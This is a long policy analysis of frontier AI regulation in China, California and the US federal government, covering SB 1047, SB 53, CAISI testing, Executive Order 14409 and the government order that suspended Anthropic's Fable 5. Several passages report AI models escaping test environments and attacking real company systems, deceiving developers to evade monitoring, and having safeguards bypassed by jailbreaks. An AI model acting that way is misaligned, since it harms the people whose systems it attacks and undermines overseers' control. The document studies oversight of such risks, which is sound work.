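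Zhang Linghan, a law professor who advised on the generative AI rules, says China's approach to frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The approach relies mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the skill to test frontier models.

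This matters more as Chinese models improve. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

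In December another Chinese company, MiniMax, said its new M4 model could escape a test environment and attack the company's own systems. It restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them separately to selected Chinese research institutions, as Ma reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risks the week before. Both companies appear to have acted voluntarily, and a company could meet the filing standard without testing for abilities like those MiniMax reported.

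Some influential people in China want that to change. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), co-led by the head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set limits in advance. The report does not represent the government's position, but its contributors include CAICT and several large Chinese AI companies. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September about what American models could do in cyberattacks, but the first of the six AI risks he listed was to China's political security, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026).

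### Experience that follows the rules

The best argument for the Chinese system is that it is already in use and companies have to comply with it. Developers can't withdraw from it as they could from a voluntary agreement with AISI, and it applies to small companies as well as large ones. Hundreds of firms have had to write test questions, inspect their training data and assign people to monitor their services. Provincial officials have handled enough applications to notice what companies find difficult.

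The rules are also easy to extend. New measures on AI companions took effect in July 2026, and TC260 has been considering eight standards for AI agents, some of them on security testing, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. CAC could similarly require tests of whether models help with cyberattacks, without waiting for the legislature.

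But CAC would be starting almost from scratch with those tests. Questioning two hundred chatbots about history and politics teaches officials little about building a practice network or telling whether a model is hiding an ability. CAICT's testers would be more useful, so CAC would have to borrow them or hire people like them. Even with the existing standard, its translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

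Outsiders can't judge how well the process works either. They can look up which services have filed, but CAC does not publish their scores, the officials' questions or the reasons for a rejection. Companies rarely publish safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results published at or before launch. Many of the other models must have been tested for filing, but only companies and officials have those results.

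Secrecy helps the government avoid discussing what it censors, but it also hides ordinary mistakes. A researcher who suspects that the 90% test misses an important danger has no scores to compare with later accidents. When the planning agency sums up China's experience for the general AI law, few people outside the government will be able to check its summary. The drafters will also have far more evidence about filtering content than about preventing cyberattacks, unless they consult CAICT and the other bodies that have tested for cyberattack risks.

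## California: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a transparency law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, although the state had no institute to test those models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly for lack of evidence, and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed a much lighter law, SB 53, which makes developers disclose how they manage severe risks. Officials were meant to learn from these disclosures before anyone wrote stricter rules. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so its rules matter far beyond the state.

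### What SB 1047 would have required

The vetoed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered new models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53.

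Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and the attorney general could have asked for unredacted records. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

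A developer whose violation led to death, injury or serious damage could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a new model with computing costs of just over $100 million, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been about $10 million.

A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen guidance, auditing standards and changes to the compute threshold, but it would not have tested models. The developer would have first judged whether a risk was unreasonable, and auditors, the attorney general and perhaps a court would have reviewed that judgement.

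### The governor's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and so applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks.

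Third, he objected to a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what models can do and how fast that is changing. He gave the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of what he wanted. But he also wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and accepted that California might have to act alone.

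Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and called any implication that it lacked a basis in evidence "patently absurd". He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

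Newsom was right about the threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 showed when it came out three months later. Researchers' support for the bill showed that serious people thought the danger was real, but not that 10²⁶ operations was the right threshold. His argument about evidence is weaker for some of the bill's other duties. For example, being able to shut down its own model helps a developer whichever danger turns out to be the real one, and that was clear without a trajectory analysis.

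Newsom also did not say what finding would have persuaded him to sign the bill. Companies had fought it hard, and nobody outside his office can say how much their opposition influenced his veto.

### The expert working group

Newsom sought help from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), their work was to focus on the analysis of AI's trajectory he had found missing.

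The three leaders and 20 colleagues published a draft in March 2025. They took comments and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17. The expert reviewers ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who is very worried about AI, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the more dramatic predictions.

The group reviewed published research and simulations, and drew lessons from the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy policy. It did not test any models or take a position on any bill. Newsom had asked for measurements, but the group instead advised on how a government could get them. A group of professors without a laboratory or special access to models probably could not have done more in nine months.

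The group found that developers shared too little about their training data, safety practices, testing before release and the effects of their models after release. As a warning, it cited the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it.

The group favoured outside assessment of models so that independent people could check what companies disclosed, with "safe harbors", or legal protection, for the evaluators. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Under many existing laws, for example, an engineer would have no protection if she reported that her company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy.

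The group proposed a system that would require developers to report accidents and allow users to do so. It thought no single numerical threshold would be enough, and that officials should be able to replace a measure as well as adjust it. It cautioned against generic tests of company size, which could miss a small firm with a powerful model, as DeepSeek had shown, and catch a huge firm in another industry that was only trying out AI.

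### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, 2025, he added disclosure requirements based on the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended the bill to require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability, but SB 53 as enacted requires neither the ability nor the disclosure.

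The bill changed most in amendments dated September 5, eight days before the final vote. Some of the group's main recommendations stayed in the bill. Large developers must publish their safety practices and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report serious incidents, and members of the public can choose to report them.

Late changes to the bill narrowed its whistleblower protection. The law still protects employees who report dangers that break no other law, as the group had suggested, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Contractors lost their protection, including outside testers hired to attack a company's model. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics had sought the safeguards these changes weakened.

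Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and a provision letting the attorney general update the law's definitions. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will advise the legislature on the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. It may recommend a definition based on what models can do, but the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

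The law's main duties depend on company size, an approach the group had warned against. They apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in the July version. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology companies lobbied before the bill was weakened. Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed his last attempt. Anthropic supported the bill. Three business associations, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the amendments but unsuccessfully sought 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. They also quoted the working group's warning about company size and argued that a law about catastrophic risk should not exempt small developers of dangerous models. They were right about that, although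 the amendments they welcomed had just raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 was the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It still applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it leaves out the smaller models that Newsom had criticized the 2024 bill for omitting.

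### What developers disclose, and to whom

SB 53 calls a company that trains a model above the compute threshold a "frontier developer", and one that also exceeds the revenue threshold a "large frontier developer". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or evades control.

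| What the developer discloses | Who must do it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | Large developers | The public | By release |
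| Summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

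The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or other state departments. Starting by January 1, 2027, it must also send the governor and the legislature an anonymised summary of these reports each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

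SB 53 does not let officials demand a model for testing or stop a release, and it sets no minimum standard for the frameworks. A developer must follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework gives lawyers a reason to keep it vague, because a company that makes few specific commitments is less likely to violate one.

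The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Several categories cover only cases in which harm has already occurred, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report such deception if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

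Suppose a company's models escape from a test and break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the company has to report the escape only if it fits the deception category. A lawyer could argue that the models exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody. A state trying to learn about AI would want to hear about such near misses.

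### Whether California can judge the disclosures

In November 2026, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53. It presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The study concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Ten months after the law took effect, the study was still advising the state on basic matters such as how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by importance.

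SB 53 relies on developers' reports but gives the state few ways to verify them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI wants stricter rules, but its description fits the text of the law. If a developer reports that its model failed to complete a cyberattack, an official can confirm that the report contains the required summary, but SB 53 gives her no right to the test records, and she can't rerun the test on an unreleased model.

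The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and SB 53 did not give it a testing unit. It has started to gain some expertise with the arrival of Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study at Oxford. But AI companies recruit from the same small group of people. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group and co-wrote the study, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI.

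The public can read the frameworks and the reports on released models, but the incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The first official summaries are not due until January 2027, and they will not name companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the confidential filings contain anything useful. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the filings could become a formality, because companies have to file even when nothing has changed. The think tank says the Office should analyse the filings and share what it learns, but the Office would need people who can notice what a summary leaves out.

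Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, is harsher about the companies' own risk reports. He thinks the reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important facts, such as cases of models acting without permission. Moses advocates stricter oversight, and this is his impression rather than a measurement. SB 53 gives the state no regular way to check it.

### Who checks the companies' claims in New York and Illinois

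New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prompted much the same argument. The first version required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. As in California, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York did set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year, so specific officials are at least responsible for reading what companies send.

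Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, requires outside audits. It goes further than the laws in California and New York, where a developer can simply report that it had no independent review. How much Illinois learns will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework is very weak. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in financial auditing, an auditor may also hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a client.

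In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on private auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which check developers' safety claims and procedures. The approval criteria are due by May 2027. A court may take an audit into account if someone later sues over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029. As Moses points out, neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit. California is in effect trying to build a supply of competent auditors before deciding whether to make companies hire them.

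### Learning first, or writing down what companies already do

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators who require disclosure do not have to guess which tests will matter in two years, and they should know more when they write the next law.

Critics respond that the state may learn very little if companies disclose only what they were already publishing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 largely codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic made the same point in its letter supporting the bill. CSIS finds a pattern across the states in which bills that mirror industry practice have become law and the most demanding ones have failed.

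Legally requiring what some developers already do voluntarily still has some value. Anthropic argued that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures. Under SB 53, a large developer that wants to drop a test from its framework has to publish the change and justify it, and a rival that never published anything has to start. This helps keep standards from slipping but produces little new evidence. That evidence was supposed to come from the reports on incidents, internal use and employees' concerns, which legislators narrowed or made confidential in September 2025.

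California acted again before that evidence became public. On September 18, 2026, after AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols and several people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). He directed state agencies to develop stronger rules, including a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the shutdown idea came from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

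Two months later, the Governor of California published the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed the register of frontier models.

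Newsom justified these proposals by citing the recent incidents, which had become known by means other than developers' filings under SB 53. He cited no such filings, but confidential reports may have influenced the recommendations, since the Office of Emergency Services advised on them.

Supporters of the veto can argue that the two years were useful. Legislators now know that models can escape from tests and attack real companies, and a 2024 statute would have committed the state to a threshold that was out of date within months. Wiener's supporters can reply that SB 1047 required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and that developers could have had both in place before the accidents of 2026. Both arguments are sound, because they concern different parts of the bill. The evidence Newsom asked for was relevant to deciding which models to cover, and he could have asked for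 a better threshold and kept the audits and the shutdown duty.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. Unless Congress overrides the law first, California would then need staff who can write safety standards for frontier models and judge whether companies meet them.

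## The US government in 2026: federal testing and the order against Anthropic's Fable 5

Congress could override California's law, but it has passed no statute on frontier models. Federal officials have tested these models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after their release. It used its powers over exports because no AI law gave it the power to do this.

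### CAISI's first three years

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that had tested face recognition. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out the other leading developers.

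President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of its public work since then has compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. It published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026.

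A few days later the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. In a PBS interview with Sy and Hudgins, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* traced the change to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April.

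CAISI had to do all this testing on a budget of about $15 million, less than a fifth of what its British counterpart gets. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

On June 9 the *Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause publishing reports on models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government, though some officials thought the executive order handed its work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to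 the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he told Cairncross and the president's science adviser that CAISI's findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed a larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and to publish what it could.

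Some results may be worth withholding, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker. But Britain's AI Security Institute had published its scores for Mythos Preview in April without revealing its test solutions. A blanket pause also covers reports like those on DeepSeek, whose models anyone can already download and test.

NIST still plans to do some public testing. In July it announced a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

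### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's reports had to wait for Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Most of the order is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models.

That section put the Treasury, the NSA (which spies on foreign communications and protects government ones) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which helps defend civilian networks) in charge. They had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework with developers. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

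The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to be a "covered frontier model". A company finishing a new model can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the company can give federal testers access for up to 30 days. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

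The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, not before its public release, so the whole process could delay that release by more than a month. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft.

None of this is compulsory. The order says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that Section 3 does not create the power to impose one, although a White House official later told Axios that the order bars such a requirement. Another section preserves the authority that other laws already give federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

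The design avoids some of the problems that compute thresholds have. A small, cheap model qualifies if it can hack well, and the NSA's director can change the cutoff without waiting for Congress. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train models on them. The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers.

But the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The testers are also customers. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that is good at hacking. That might make its tests more realistic, but it could also affect its judgement about which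 partners should have the model.

The Congressional Research Service found other gaps. The order provided no new funding and did not define a "covered" model. Major developers could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models on federal systems would also make those systems an attractive target for foreign spies.

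### The order against Fable 5

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix software flaws. It released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had released before, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

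At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

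The table sets out the main events, including the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials delayed while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Company announcement |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users | Anthropic's account of the letter |
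| June 25 | Two White House offices ask OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 | An unnamed source; OpenAI confirmed a government request the next day |
| June 26 | OpenAI starts a limited preview; the government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Company statements |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
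| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Company announcement |
| July 7 | OpenAI announces that GPT-5.6 will go on general release on July 9 | Company announcement |

### What the government feared

Another company had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Ramkumar told PBS that officials worried users could get past protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to DW, the officials were particularly concerned about foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, which could use such models to find flaws in software. That would explain why the order was about foreigners.

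Officials may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

The fear had some basis. The British institute's tests had already shown that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. Fable 5 came from the same line of models, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. If the safeguards had a serious flaw, every day of delay gave attackers more time to find it. A government can reverse a halt after a few days, unlike the damage from an attack on a hospital. This is a good argument for a short halt while somebody checks the safeguards, but it does not explain why the government's letter to Anthropic gave no details.

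Anthropic replied that the reported technique did not let people do anything new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, and all eight could do it. They included one of Anthropic's own small, cheap models and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that an American export order against Anthropic does not restrict.

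Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Ramkumar said many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report agreed with the company and thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The government has not published its own analysis, so outsiders can't check whether it knew something they didn't.

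CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's public reports were reportedly on hold, so the public had to rely on Anthropic for CAISI's assessment.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If one attempt in a hundred got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and it also monitors users for repeated misuse. The filter now also stops more programmers who are only trying to fix their own code.

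The government first allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to DW, citing Reuters, he told the company in a letter that he had lifted the restrictions after it agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks.

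Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign its own staff to help them, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It offered them significant computing power as well. That is valuable to CAISI, which has $15 million a year, but somewhat awkward, because the centre may come to depend on it to test Anthropic's models.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

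While Fable 5 was unavailable, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. A source told Axios about the request, which its article *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

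OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the government requested the limited preview. It says that OpenAI "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government "approved" the roughly 20 companies. Sharing differs from approval because a company that only shares a list can still add a customer whom officials dislike.

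OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 had reached the highest danger level in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI still agreed to the delay because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

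CAISI then did further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to the unnamed source for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The source said the government had approved a general release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Legally, that is what the executive order provides for. But OpenAI had just watched the government switch off its main competitor's best product, so it had a strong reason to treat a request as an instruction. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay published the day the preview began, argued that the order had created a licensing system that was involuntary in practice, and gave the two cases as evidence.

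### An export law used on a chatbot

The Commerce Department can control exports of sensitive technology. Its rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This makes sense for jet engine blueprints, because an engineer who has seen them can take the knowledge home.

Fable 5 customers receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, and each answer is generated when the customer asks for it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that the rules fit, because the department has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items. But a Biden-era rule was to create the category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the Trump administration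 rescinded that rule in May 2025.

Anthropic complied at once, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later, so the legal question stayed largely theoretical. The next company might challenge such an order. Just Security argues that the executive order could not lawfully have set up compulsory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

The export rules also made the order a poor match for its purpose, because they used nationality as a proxy for malicious intent. A Canadian nurse who posed no threat lost access, while the order's wording would have let an American criminal keep using the model. Because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, the order ended up covering hundreds of millions of people.

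Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold, came after customers had started relying on the model, and hit a company the administration was already fighting. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

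### The framework nobody outside can read

The deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1. Two days later an official said it had been finished on time, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 government staff went through it with selected companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

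The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but does not specify whether the framework should be secret or public. Some of the framework probably covers ordinary matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the rules for handling a company's model. Knowing how many days the testers get would probably not help an attacker.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the framework can plan its next release around it, while a small company may promise customers a launch date before learning that the government wants a month to review the model.

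On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right also called for the framework to be published. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them.

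The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House had still not published the framework by early December.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The September request that interrupted the British institute's access had already stopped such sharing in practice. Officials have since dropped the request, but outsiders can't tell whether the framework itself changed.

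The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. A company that refused to take part and released its model anyway would test that claim, but none is publicly known to have done so since August. The closest case is Fable 5, if Politico is right that Anthropic refused a request before it received an order.

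Even a framework that everyone followed would not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because a government review in the last month before release is too late to stop what happens during a company's own tests.

### Outside review of the classified benchmarks

Budd and the coalition want more published. That would help with the framework, but the benchmarks are harder to publish because releasing the test questions would spoil the benchmarks. Outsiders can check a secret test without its being released to everyone.

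The simplest option is to publish the method and keep the questions private. The NSA could say what kinds of task it uses, how many attempts, what tools and how much computing power a model gets, and how the model's scores compare with those of human professionals. The British institute already publishes much of this about its own cyber tests. The NSA could also release old questions after replacing them, so that researchers could check whether they were any good.

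Outside scientists with security clearances could examine the rest. They could run the same model through the test twice to see whether the score is stable, or check whether models with high scores also succeed on realistic networks. One such group, JASON, is made up mostly of academics and has advised the US government on nuclear weapons and other secret programmes since 1960.

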